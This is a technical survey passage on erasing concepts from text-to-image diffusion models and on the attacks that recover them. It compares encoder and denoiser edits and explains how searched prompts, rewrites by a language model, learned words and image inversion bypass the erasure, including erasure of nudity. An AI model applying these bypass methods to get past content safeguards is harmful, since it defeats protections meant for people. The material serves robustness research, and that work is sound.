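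Other training choices also had large effects, even when the edit stayed in the encoder. When Zhang and colleagues took the harmless prompts from either of two lists of objects, with or without the language-model filter, the attack success rate ranged from 21.13% to 51.41%, while FID stayed between 18.85 and 19.34. Two other ways of adding the adversarial vector to the prompt gave attack success rates of 36.63% and 45.07%. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the rate from 13.18% to 36.63% and the CLIP score from 28.2 to 30.0.

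All these variants had a lower success rate than AdvUnlearn in the U-Net, so the encoder's advantage doesn't depend on one particular setting, although its size varies with the settings. Zhang and colleagues tuned these choices on the encoder, and the U-Net version might also improve if they were tuned for it.

In the experiments, the number of encoder layers that needed training depended on the concept. Training only the first layer worked well enough for objects and styles. For nudity, the first few layers alone gave too little protection, and training more layers improved robustness. Nudity may need a larger edit because it can appear in a picture even when no single word in the prompt names it.

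A trained encoder can also replace the original one in other models. Zhang and colleagues transferred theirs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to three related models without further training. UnlearnDiff's success rate fell from 95.74% to 16.20% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 83.10% to 42.96% in Protogen and from 90.14% to 61.27% in DreamShaper. The last two are community models whose denoisers probably differ more from the original, so the same vectors don't have quite the same effect.

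### TEA and its risk bound

AdvUnlearn is slow because each update requires a new attack. Text Encoder Alignment (*TEA*; Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) needs no attacks during training. It trains the encoder until a classifier can't distinguish the vectors for prompts with the concept from those for prompts without it.

They describe an image generator as two functions, an encoder $\tau$ followed by a generator $G$, which here means the denoiser and everything after it. Training changes only $\tau$. Let $h(z)$ be the probability that $G$ produces an image of the concept from the text vectors $z$. Because $G$ stays fixed, $h$ also stays fixed.

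The risk $R_{\text{concept}}$ is the average of $h$ over prompts that ask for the concept, and $R_{\text{safe}}$ is its average over prompts that don't. Farashah and colleagues prove that

$$R_{\text{concept}}\le R_{\text{safe}}+\tfrac12\,d,\qquad d=2\sup_{\eta}\big|P_{\text{safe}}(\eta=1)-P_{\text{concept}}(\eta=1)\big|$$

The distance $d$ measures how well the best classifier $\eta$ separates the two groups of vectors. It is 0 if that classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it separates them perfectly.

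Suppose a model draws a church for 1% of prompts that don't mention churches, and the best classifier marks 55% of church prompts and 45% of other prompts as "church". The difference is 0.10, so $d$ is 0.2. The risk for church prompts is then at most 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.11.

The proof uses the rule "$h(z)$ is greater than $t$" as a classifier, for any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. This rule can't separate the groups better than the best classifier, so the share of church prompts above the threshold exceeds the share of other prompts by at most $d/2$. Averaging each group's share over all thresholds gives that group's risk, so the two risks also differ by at most $d/2$.

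TEA reduces $d$ by training a small classifier, the discriminator, alongside the encoder. The discriminator learns to distinguish the vectors of concept prompts, such as "a church in a forest", from those of matched anchor prompts, such as "a building in a forest". The encoder learns to produce concept vectors that the discriminator classifies as anchor vectors. Another loss keeps the anchor prompts' vectors close to their original directions, which should keep $R_{\text{safe}}$ low. For nudity, Farashah and colleagues used 50 concept prompts with five anchors each, and training took about five seconds on one A100 graphics card. They give AdvUnlearn's training time as about 15 hours.

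The discriminator receives the vector of every word, including words that both prompts share. In "a church in a forest", the vector for "forest" can carry information about the church. When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the vectors of the words that named the concept, the success rate of MMA-Diffusion prompts rose from 1.2% to 28.3%. TEA doesn't align the padding vectors directly, but the low success rate suggests that training changes them too.

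On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA reduced the average success rate of three sets of prepared adversarial prompts from 92.58% to 1.14%. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.45 to 30.72. TEA also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a transformer denoiser and three text encoders (two CLIP models and one T5). With a separate discriminator for each encoder, the average success rate fell from 42.79% to 7.49%, and the CLIP score from 32.25 to 31.13. DES, which also edits the text encoder, left the success rate at 24.86%. TEA's result on this model shows that an encoder edit can work even when no single CLIP layer is decisive.

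### HiRM trains the first block to change the last

HiRM, short for High-Level Representation Misdirection, returns to the layer that causal tracing picked out. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, train only the first of CLIP's 12 transformer blocks. They measure the effect at the last block, with the loss

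$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_i-s_i\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the last block's output at position $i$ of a prompt that names the concept, and $s_i$ is its target. In the version HiRM-R, the target is a random direction. In HiRM-S, it is the output for another concept, so "Van Gogh" might receive the vectors for "painting". When they erased objects, Lee and colleagues used "elephant" as the replacement.

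The two places are separate because the first block handles parts and features that many concepts share, while complete meanings form only in later blocks. Forcing the first block's own output towards a new target therefore damages unrelated prompts. Lee and colleagues compared several edits on 931 prompts that can lead to nudity, and used everyday captions to measure the damage. All the edits in the table change weights in the first block.

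| Edit | Prompts that produced nudity | CLIP score on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.81% | 31.0 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 7.09% | 27.3 |
| Random target at the first block | 0.75% | 18.7 |
| Random target at the last block (HiRM-R) | 2.47% | 30.1 |

The last two edits train the same block and use the same kind of target, but one damages the model much more than the other. The choice of where to measure the loss can therefore affect quality as much as the choice of which weights to change.

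HiRM was also precise when erasing harmless concepts. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark built on images of objects in different painting styles, HiRM-S suppressed the erased object in 96.2% of pictures, and a classifier still recognised the other objects in 97.8%. The figures for ESD were 92.2% and 55.8%. HiRM needed 1.6 gigabytes of memory, about a tenth of what ESD needed.

UnlearnDiff's success rate at producing nudity was 19.01% against HiRM-S, close to the 21.13% that Zhang and colleagues measured against AdvUnlearn. Training one block can therefore be enough to resist nudity attacks, at least with HiRM's loss. The attack succeeded 53.52% of the time against Diff-QuickFix, which edits part of the same block with a formula.

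### Comparing encoder edits with denoiser edits

Farashah and colleagues conclude that methods which erase in the text encoder are more robust against adversarial attacks. Their test with celebrities supports this. After each method had erased ten people from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the UnlearnDiff attack recovered them in 4% of attempts against TEA and 6% against both AdvUnlearn and DES, all of which edit the encoder. Against methods that edit the denoiser, it succeeded in 38% of attempts for GLoCE, which adds small modules, 76% for UCE and 92% for ESD. With 50 pictures per method, the differences among the encoder edits mean little, but the gap between them and the denoiser edits is too large to be chance.

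Their main test on nudity gave less clear results. The table gives the average success rate of adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D, another prompt-search attack.

| Method | Edited part | Average attack success rate | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | None | 92.58% | 31.45 |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 55.96% | 31.10 |
| UCE | Cross-attention projections | 43.36% | 31.28 |
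| ESD | Denoiser | 32.62% | 30.55 |
| SalUn | Denoiser | 4.03% | 28.80 |
| GLoCE | Denoiser | 3.10% | 30.16 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 1.38% | 29.17 |
| DES | Text encoder | 1.18% | 30.48 |
| TEA | Text encoder | 1.14% | 30.72 |

Three of the four encoder edits have the lowest rates, but the fourth, Safe-CLIP, has a higher rate than any of the denoiser edits listed. Two denoiser edits, SalUn and GLoCE, come within three percentage points of the best methods. SalUn, which changes only the U-Net weights that matter most for the concept, produced considerably worse images, with an FID of 36.44 compared with 13.96 for TEA. GLoCE had almost the same FID as TEA, but it makes generation about 20% slower and was much easier to attack in the celebrity test.

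Lee and colleagues also found overlap between encoder and denoiser edits when they used UnlearnDiff to attack nudity erasure. The attack succeeded less often against two denoiser edits, SalUn (9.80%) and EraseDiff (18.31%), than against HiRM-S (19.01%), an encoder edit. Diff-QuickFix, which also edits the encoder, was easier to attack than the denoiser edits UCE (35.21%) and MACE (41.03%). The strongest evidence for editing the encoder is therefore still the controlled comparison with AdvUnlearn, because most other comparisons change both the training method and the location.

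Editing the encoder also has an advantage against the attacks that Farashah and colleagues consider. Their attackers write or optimise prompts, and some can read the model's weights, but every prompt still goes through the edited encoder. An encoder can turn text into only some of the possible vectors, and a successful edit leaves few or none of those that produce the concept. After a denoiser edit, prompts can still produce all the old vectors, so the denoiser has to respond safely to each of them.

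An edit to the text encoder can also affect learned words, but in tests by Zhang and colleagues, learned words from Concept Inversion were much more successful at bypassing the edit than searched prompts were.

| Erased concept | ESD in U-Net, searched prompt | AdvUnlearn in encoder, searched prompt | AdvUnlearn in encoder, learned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.24% | 21.13% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 2% | 28% |
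| Church | 60% | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 58% | 14% | 48% |
| Garbage truck | 26% | 8% | 44% |
| Tench | 48% | 4% | 24% |

Learned words recovered the four objects in 38% of attempts on average. In separate tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, learned words recovered 31.8% of concepts from ESD's deep version and 71.2% from UCE. The studies used different concepts and prompts, so their results are only roughly comparable, but they provide no evidence that AdvUnlearn resists learned words better than a deep denoiser edit does. AdvUnlearn's large advantage in the U-Net comparison was against searched prompts. TEA's published tests include no learned words.

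Lee and colleagues also tried two attacks that interfere with the picture during generation. In the first, the unedited model ran the first five steps and a model with HiRM-S ran the rest, which produced a recognisable concept in 9.4% of cases. The second added noise at each step and succeeded in 7.0% of cases. HiRM-S did better than UCE, against which the attacks succeeded in 42.7% and 21.9% of cases, and it did less damage to unrelated concepts. But in the original design of both tests, the prompt still names the erased concept. If Lee and colleagues kept that design, the edited encoder continued to steer the picture towards the replacement for most or all of the steps. If an attacker instead supplied a picture and an unrelated prompt, the prompt would not trigger the edit.

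An edit to one text encoder can also fail because a second, unedited encoder still conveys the concept. FLUX.1-dev, a newer model, encodes the prompt with both CLIP and T5. Lee and colleagues replaced only its CLIP encoder with one trained by HiRM-R, so the denoiser still received T5's encoding of the whole prompt. The success rate of a set of Ring-A-Bell prompts fell from 88.42% to 37.89%. EraseAnything, a denoiser edit designed for FLUX, lowered it to 29.47%, and Ablating Concepts, another denoiser edit, lowered it to 11.58%. Combining HiRM-R with either denoiser edit was more effective than using one method alone, lowering the rate to 3.16% with no measurable change in CLIP score compared with the denoiser edit alone.

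TEA's risk bound doesn't cover inputs that avoid the encoder, and even for prompts it limits only the average risk. An average of 0.11 could mean that each church prompt works 11% of the time, or that 11 prompts in 100 always work, in which case an attacker needs to find only one of them. The bound also applies to a particular distribution of prompts, while an attacker looks for unusual ones.

The measurements don't give the bound a numerical value either. Farashah and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the average of each prompt's word vectors and found that TEA made the two groups harder to separate at every transformer layer. But the proof requires a set of classifiers that includes the rules based on $h$, which depends on how the denoiser responds to all the vectors together. A linear classifier trained on their average may therefore fail to separate prompts that the denoiser still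 treats differently.

The bound doesn't cover vectors that the encoder never produces. Suppose the text space has two dimensions, and the original encoder maps "church" to (1, 0) and "building" to (0, 1). Suppose also that the generator draws a church with probability 0.80 from the first vector and 0.01 from the second. After a perfect edit, both words map to (0, 1), so $d$ is zero and the bound is 0.01. The generator hasn't changed, so it still draws a church with probability 0.80 from (1, 0). The bound doesn't cover that vector because neither group of prompts now maps to it.

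In a real model, an attacker wouldn't have to search for such a vector. The original CLIP encoder is public, and its output for "a photo of a church" already works as input to the unchanged denoiser. Someone who can insert text vectors directly, or put the original encoder back, can reproduce the unedited model's pictures exactly. The same vectors would not necessarily work after a denoiser edit, because the edit changes the weights that process them.

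## Paraphrases and searched prompts

Inserting text vectors or replacing the text encoder requires control over the software that runs the model. Someone who uses an image generator through a website can only type prompts, but may still be able to recover an erased concept by describing it in other words or by using a program to search for text that produces it.

### Describing an object without its name

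A developer can train an edit on the word "banana", but a user can instead ask for a yellow fruit that monkeys like (an example from *A Concept is More Than a Word*, by Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The denoiser receives different text vectors for the description than for the name, so if the edit changed only the response to the name, the model may still draw a banana.

The developer could extend the edit to every vector near the name's vector, but distance in CLIP's text space does not reliably reflect similarity in meaning. *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) reports distances of 0.419 between "dog" and "cat", 0.466 between "dog" and "pig", and 0.539 between "dog" and "guide dog". An edit centered on "dog" and wide enough to cover "guide dog" would therefore also cover "cat" and "pig".

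To test reworded prompts, Xue and colleagues had a language model list other ways to name 20 objects, including synonyms and narrower terms such as "puppy" for "dog". It also listed similar objects that the edited model should still draw. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then checked whether each picture showed the requested object.

| Method | Erased object, name | Erased object, other expressions | Similar objects |
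|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83.33% | 91.60% | 80.63% |
| ESD-x | 3.33% | 39.92% | 69.89% |
| MACE | 2.10% | 9.05% | 68.84% |
| UCE | 1.27% | 8.40% | 14.58% |
| Receler | 2.40% | 7.09% | 8.71% |
| CRCE | 1.25% | 26.31% | 79.56% |

ESD-x almost completely suppressed the concept when prompts used its name, but many other expressions still produced it. UCE and Receler, a method that adds small modules to the denoiser's cross-attention layers, blocked more of these expressions but also left the model unable to generate most similar objects. MACE gave about the same protection as UCE and Receler with much less damage to similar objects.

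CRCE, the paper's own method, adds other expressions for the erased object to ESD's loss, along with similar objects to preserve. The model still generated the erased object for 12.81% of the expressions used in training and 26.31% of new ones. Training on more phrases therefore helps, but less with phrases the developer didn't think of.

Close synonyms bypass edits less often than these results might suggest. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a test using only synonyms that produced the intended object in the unedited model, such as "chapel", "cathedral" and "basilica" for "church". Each edit removed five objects at once. When prompted with these synonyms, the unedited model produced pictures for which a classifier listed the erased object among its five best guesses 92.5% of the time. This fell to 18.4% after ESD, 15.3% after MACE and 0.8% after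 UCE. The edits also affected synonyms for objects that the model should have kept, with the same measure falling from 92.5% to 62.8% after ESD, 73.3% after MACE and 43.8% after UCE.

More indirect prompts can bypass an edit without using a synonym. In *Erasing with Precision* (2025), a request for a painting of a starry night still produced Van Gogh's style after a method called SPM had erased it. Prompts for specific members of an erased category can also work. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), models still drew laptops after the concept "electronic" was erased.

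Pham, Nguyen and colleagues tried to close such gaps by training on prompts that put the concept's name in many everyday contexts. They added these prompts to an existing method, AP, and erased the video-game character Mario. On prompts that described Mario without naming him, a resemblance score out of 100 fell only from 38.13 to 33.75. In a separate test on ten celebrities, the same change reduced the score from 39.63 to 14.94 under an attack that adds noise during generation. The gain against descriptions was probably small because every training prompt still contained the concept's name.

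### Searching for tokens

Prompting4Debugging, or P4D, searches for a prompt that makes the erased model behave like the original. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, minimise

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p')\rVert^2$$

where $\theta^*$ are the original weights, $\theta$ are the erased model's weights, $p$ names the concept and $p'$ is the candidate prompt. AdvUnlearn uses a similar search during training.

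UnlearnDiff, whose full name is UnlearnDiffAtk, doesn't need the original model. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, add noise to a picture of the concept and minimise the erased model's prediction error:

$$L(p')=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p')\rVert^2\right]$$

This is the loss that textual inversion minimises, except that $p'$ must consist of existing tokens. Zhang and colleagues derive it by treating the denoiser as a classifier. If all prompts are equally likely beforehand, the probability that $p'$ is the right label for a picture $x$ is

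$$P_\theta(p'\mid x)=\frac{e^{-L(p')}}{\sum_j e^{-L(p_j)}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{L(p')-L(p_j)}}$$

The best label for a picture of a church is therefore the prompt that most helps the model remove noise from it. Each term in the last sum is at most $\tfrac12e^{2L(p')}+\tfrac12e^{-2L(p_j)}$. Only the first part of this bound depends on $p'$, so the attack can minimise $L(p')$ and ignore the other labels.

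Both methods use gradients to find a direction that lowers the loss, then replace the resulting vectors with real tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested them on models from which ESD had erased one concept, using 50 prompts for each. The attack figures include prompts that worked without an attack.

| Erased concept | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% |
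| Tench | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% |
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 30% | 32% |

UnlearnDiff recovered churches equally often when the pictures guiding its search came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a different version from the erased model. Against Forget-Me-Not, it recovered the four objects in 96–100% of cases, but 40–52% of the prompts had already worked before the attack. UnlearnDiff adds a few tokens before the original prompt, which usually still names the concept, so a simple word filter could block many of the prompts that get past the edited weights.

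Chin and colleagues also tested whether prompts for nudity transferred between safeguards. Of the prompts that P4D found on ESD, 95% also worked against Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting, but only 18% of the prompts found on Safe Latent Diffusion worked against ESD. The researchers turned off Safe Latent Diffusion's guidance while searching for prompts against it, so those prompts were fitted to unedited weights. The difference therefore doesn't show that guidance is much weaker than edited weights.

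Ring-A-Bell needs no access to the erased model during the search, only a text encoder $f$ like the one that the model uses. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, first estimate a direction for the concept from pairs of prompts, such as "a hill with a church" and "a hill":

$$\hat c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(p_i^+)-f(p_i^-)\right]$$

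Here $p_i^+$ contains the concept and $p_i^-$ does not. Averaging over $N$ pairs cancels much of what is specific to any one scene. The program then adds this direction to the encoding of an ordinary prompt $p$ and looks for tokens whose encoding is close to the result:

$$\min_{p'}\lVert f(p')-[f(p)+\eta\hat c]\rVert^2$$

The strength $\eta$ determines how much of the concept to add. A genetic algorithm searches for the tokens by repeatedly combining and altering the best candidates.

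In tests on nudity, Ring-A-Bell raised the success rate from 12.63% to 35.79% against ESD and from 58.95% to 89.47% against Ablating Concepts. It also raised the unedited model's rate from 52.63% to 93.68%, so part of the increase came from asking for the concept more strongly.

The method is well suited to bypassing denoiser edits because they leave the text encoder unchanged, so the attacker can calculate exactly which vectors the denoiser will receive. An edited encoder turns the same tokens into different vectors. Tokens chosen for CLIP may also work poorly with T5.

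### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can produce readable prompts instead of strings of unrelated tokens. *ReLAPSe* (2026) describes an attack that trains a language model by reinforcement learning. The reward is how much a prompt improves the erased model's noise prediction compared with an empty prompt, so the attacker needs access to the model's internal predictions.

*Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) presents Black-box Embedding-Aware Prompting (BEAP), an attack that needs only the erased model's finished pictures. A language model rewrites a prompt, the erased model generates pictures from it, and other programs score the pictures for the presence of the erased concept, their match to the original request and image quality. The language model uses these scores to write new prompts. It also receives a list of related words that the attacker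 compiles with a separate text encoder. Each search is limited to 100 pictures.

Komaei Koma and colleagues started from 200 prompts associated with nudity and attacked five erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They judged success with a detector that had not guided the search. The strict measure in the last column also requires good image quality and a close match to the original request.

| Method | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | BEAP | BEAP, strict |
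|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6% | 32% | 60% | 99% | 28% |
| ESD | 46% | 55% | 61% | 95% | 69% |
| MACE | 12% | 2% | 22% | 97% | 42% |
| SPM | 46% | 60% | 68% | 99% | 72% |
| Receler | 26% | 61% | 70% | 99% | 55% |

BEAP succeeded in 97.8% of searches on average, compared with 56.2% for UnlearnDiff, even though UnlearnDiff uses the erased model's weights. BEAP needed about 32 pictures per search, counting each failed search as 100 pictures. Without the list of related words, it still averaged 94.6%, so the language model and the feedback accounted for most of its success.

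A search succeeds if it finds one prompt that works within its limit, so the high success rate doesn't mean that nearly every rewritten prompt works. Even the unedited model produced nudity for only 50% of the original prompts, so some of BEAP's gain came from clearer requests and repeated attempts. A fairer baseline would give the attacker the same number of rewrites without feedback.

Under the strict measure, the average fell to 53.2% for BEAP and 18.8% for UnlearnDiff. This comparison favours BEAP, whose search uses the quality and matching scores directly. It also makes UCE look more robust than it was, because the UCE model's pictures scored poorly for quality even without an attack.

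MACE's results varied the most between attacks. Ring-A-Bell's prompts worked less often than the original prompts, and UnlearnDiff succeeded 22% of the time, but BEAP succeeded 97% of the time. MACE's resistance to searched tokens therefore did not predict its resistance to fluent rewrites.

A smaller test with golf balls gave a similar result. The model edited with Receler generated no golf balls for 50 ordinary prompts. Ring-A-Bell recovered them in 8% of cases and BEAP in 92%. The model edited with UCE was not useful for testing bypasses because it still generated golf balls for 88% of the ordinary prompts.

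All five edits are outside the text encoder, including SPM, which adds small modules to the denoiser as Receler does. None of these studies ran a natural-language search against an edited text encoder. AdvUnlearn and TEA resisted many searched tokens, but given the result for MACE, fluent prompts might still bypass them. The handwritten prompt "Starry Night painting" did bypass Diff-QuickFix, which edits the text encoder.

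### Gibberish filters

A token search rewards text only for its effect on the model, so the result is often unreadable. A filter can detect this with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$th of the text's $n$ tokens. A perplexity of 500 means that the language model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a uniform choice among 500 tokens.

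Komaei Koma and colleagues measured a mean perplexity of 505 for the original prompts, 4,736 for Ring-A-Bell's and 569 for BEAP's. A gibberish detector flagged all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts but only 26% of BEAP's. It also flagged 51% of the original prompts, so a service that used it would reject many normal requests. Stricter settings would not fix this, because the detector already flags BEAP's prompts less often than the originals. A filter has to recognise what the text describes to stop BEAP's prompts.

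### Existing tokens and learned words

Unlike a learned word, a prompt is limited to existing tokens. Suppose each token were a single number, the available values were 0, 1 and 3, and the model drew a church only between 1.7 and 1.9. Textual inversion could learn 1.8, but no single token would work. Combining tokens gives many more possibilities. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, so there are about $3\times10^{23}$ five-token sequences. These are far too many to try one by one, but they still cover only isolated points in the space available to learned words.

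Searching the larger space can give worse results. Chin and colleagues compared P4D with a version that could use any vectors, on prompts that ESD had blocked. When they generated a whole new prompt, existing tokens recovered French horns in 62.62% of cases and unrestricted vectors in 25.02%. For cars, the figures were 40.42% and 33.73%. When they inserted tokens into the original prompt instead, unrestricted vectors did slightly better for French horns (30.14% against 29.50%) and clearly better for cars (41.54% against 34.87%). The unrestricted search can also use every token sequence, so its best possible solution can't have a higher loss. Where it did worse, either it missed that solution or a lower loss didn't produce a better picture.

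The attacks also need different kinds of access.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What enters the model |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A prompt box | Ordinary language |
| BEAP | A prompt box, the returned pictures, a language model and scoring tools | Ordinary language |
| Ring-A-Bell | A prompt box and a similar text encoder | Mostly meaningless tokens |
| UnlearnDiff | The erased model's weights and a picture of the concept | A prompt with a few unusual tokens |
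| P4D | The weights of the erased and original models | Existing tokens, often in a meaningless order |
| Learned word | Model weights, example pictures and a way to insert the vector | A vector that need not match any token |

Learned words are much more effective when they are learned with access to the erased model. Weng and colleagues tested ten everyday classes, including birds, cats and trucks. Words learned on the erased model recovered the class in 91.07% of cases for ESD, 90.40% for UCE and 56.00% for Receler, compared with 41.20%, 35.67% and 12.40% for words learned on the unedited model.

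## Starting from an image instead of a text

A learned word still enters through the text encoder, so an edit to the text pathway can act on it. Latent inversion uses no words. The attacker computes the starting noise that reproduces an existing picture, such as a photograph of a church, and runs the edited model from that noise with an empty prompt.

### Running generation backwards

Inversion needs a sampler that adds no randomness along the way, so that each starting noise leads to exactly one picture. The usual choice is DDIM, short for Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models. A latent at step $t$ mixes the clean latent, with weight $a_t$, and noise, with weight $b_t$, where $a_t^2+b_t^2=1$. The weight $a_t$ is 1 for a clean picture and close to 0 at the start of generation. At each step, DDIM uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean latent, then mixes the two again with slightly less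 noise:

$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{a_t},\qquad z_{t-1}=a_{t-1}\,\hat z_0+b_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

Solving for $z_t$ gives the step in the other direction:

$$z_t=\frac{a_t}{a_{t-1}}\,z_{t-1}+\left(b_t-\frac{a_t\,b_{t-1}}{a_{t-1}}\right)\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

The right-hand side contains $z_t$, which is the unknown. Standard inversion replaces the noise prediction for $z_t$ with the one for $z_{t-1}$, which is almost the same if the steps are small. It starts from the clean image and repeats this update until it reaches the noisiest step.

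A text-side edit has little to act on when the prompt is empty. The two predictions in the guidance formula are then identical, so the sampler follows the empty-prompt prediction at any guidance scale. The text encoder always turns an empty prompt into the same 77 vectors. An encoder edit matters only if it changes those vectors, and an edit to the cross-attention projections matters only if it changes the keys and values computed from them. A developer who trains an edit on the word "church" has no reason to change the vectors, keys or values for an empty prompt.

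### Prompts, learned words and inverted pictures compared

In December 2025, Weng and colleagues published M-ErasureBench, which tests erased models with all three kinds of input. They applied it to ESD, UCE and Receler. Receler trains its added modules against adversarial prompts. For each of the ten everyday classes, they generated 150 pictures with the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used them both as examples for learned words and as pictures to invert. The table shows how often an object detector found the erased class.

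| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the concept's name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Word learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Word learned on the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, from slightly noisy pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Picture inverted on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
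| Picture inverted on the erased model, concept's name | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
| Picture inverted on the unedited model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Picture inverted on the unedited model, concept's name | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

The detector found the right class in 96.1% of the original pictures, so white-box inversion with an empty prompt recovered almost everything. Receler's adversarial training protected it well against text the attacker had prepared elsewhere, but made no difference against this inversion.

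Inverting the image on the unedited model shows more clearly what each edit changed. The resulting starting noise fits the original denoiser, so it reproduces the picture only if the erased model makes nearly the same predictions for an empty prompt. UCE's rate of 95.2% is no lower than its rate with noise fitted to the edited model, so rewriting the key and value projections left those predictions almost unchanged. The lower rates for Receler and ESD suggest that their training also altered generation without a prompt. An attacker who inverts on the erased model can compensate for such changes, and the three methods then become indistinguishable.

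The lower rates with the concept's name may be due to guidance rather than the edit. With the prompt "object", white-box inversion recovered 55.7% of concepts from ESD and 56.9% from Receler, about the same as with the name. Any prompt makes the two predictions in the guidance formula differ, and a guidance scale of 7.5 amplifies the difference, which can move the image off its denoising path.

Weng and colleagues also inverted pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used the resulting noise to generate images with erased versions of 1.4. The rates were 89.9% for ESD and 90.5% for Receler, both higher than with noise from 1.4 itself. They suggest that the mismatch produces latents outside the region where the edit learned to suppress the concept. That explanation does not fit UCE, whose rate fell from 95.2% with noise from 1.4 to 78.1% with noise from 1.5.

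### TINA and TINA+

Ordinary inversion works less well when the test requires finer detail. In *TINA*, published in March 2026, Qianlong Xiang and colleagues tried to recover tench from a model edited with ESD. A classifier had to recognise this particular fish, whereas M-ErasureBench's detector only had to find something like a truck. Standard inversion with a prompt that named the concept succeeded in only 30% of attempts, because the edit counteracted the prompt. EasyInv, an improved inversion method, succeeded in 24% with an empty prompt. Without text, small approximation errors build up with each step, so the picture keeps its layout but loses detail.

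TINA (Text-free Inversion Attack) reduces these errors by adjusting each latent until the two sides of the exact equation agree. It recovered tench in 70% of attempts, but in 46% when the adjustment stopped too early.

*TINA+*, from August 2026, adds a check that rejects some implausible paths from picture to noise. Xiang and colleagues used it on twelve erasure methods, and the table compares it with UnlearnDiff's searched prompts. The object columns are averages over churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench, with 50 target pictures each.

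| Method | Edited part | Objects, searched prompt | Objects, TINA+ | Van Gogh's style, searched prompt | Van Gogh's style, TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 8.5% | 85.0% | 2% | 68% |
| MACE | Cross-attention projections | – | – | 56% | 72% |
| RECE | Cross-attention projections | – | – | 64% | 72% |
| SPM | Modules added to the denoiser | 89.0% | 86.5% | 88% | 74% |
| ESD | Denoiser | 50.5% | 78.0% | 32% | 60% |
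| SalUn | Denoiser | 49.0% | 82.5% | – | – |
| EraseDiff | Denoiser | 43.5% | 84.5% | – | – |
| STEREO | Denoiser | 6.0% | 72.5% | 0% | 46% |

These methods differ widely in how well they resist searched prompts, but hardly at all in how well they resist TINA+. AdvUnlearn's result against TINA+ follows almost directly from where it edits the model. It leaves the original denoiser unchanged, so with an empty prompt TINA+ is in effect attacking the unedited model.

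The table lacks a baseline, but *VisualErase*, a later paper by the same group, reports that TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style from the unedited model in 76% of attempts. The recovery rates after edits to the encoder and the projections are within eight points of that, a difference that could be chance with 50 pictures. STEREO's 30-point reduction is too large to be chance, and ESD's 16-point reduction could be a small real effect. Editing the denoiser is clearly not enough by itself, since SalUn and EraseDiff did at most a few points better on objects than SPM or AdvUnlearn.

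Learned words did much worse than TINA+ on Van Gogh's style, succeeding in 8% of attempts against ESD and 4% against STEREO. One reason, unrelated to erasure, is that the learned words mostly produced portraits of Van Gogh himself, which the style classifier did not count.

TINA+ also appeared to recover nudity from nearly every model, with rates of 74% to 100%. Those rates were measured with a detector called NudeNet, but Xiang and colleagues later found that it often flags harmless or censored pictures. With a stricter judge, TINA+ succeeded in 42.4% of attempts against the unedited model and 41.5% against UCE. The NudeNet rates were therefore much too high, but UCE still gave no measurable protection.

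The attack can also work on models without a U-Net. Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, whose denoiser is a transformer. Ordinary prompts then produced no recognisable parachutes, but TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 attempts.

### Whether the starting noise carries the picture

Someone who inverts a photograph of a church already has a picture of a church, and gets back roughly the same one. The practical danger is therefore smaller than a reader might infer from the percentages, and is probably greatest in services that let users edit uploaded pictures. The starting noise also comes from the picture, so the output may simply reproduce information from the picture. That would weaken the stronger argument for inversion, which is that it reveals what a model retains after a concept is erased.

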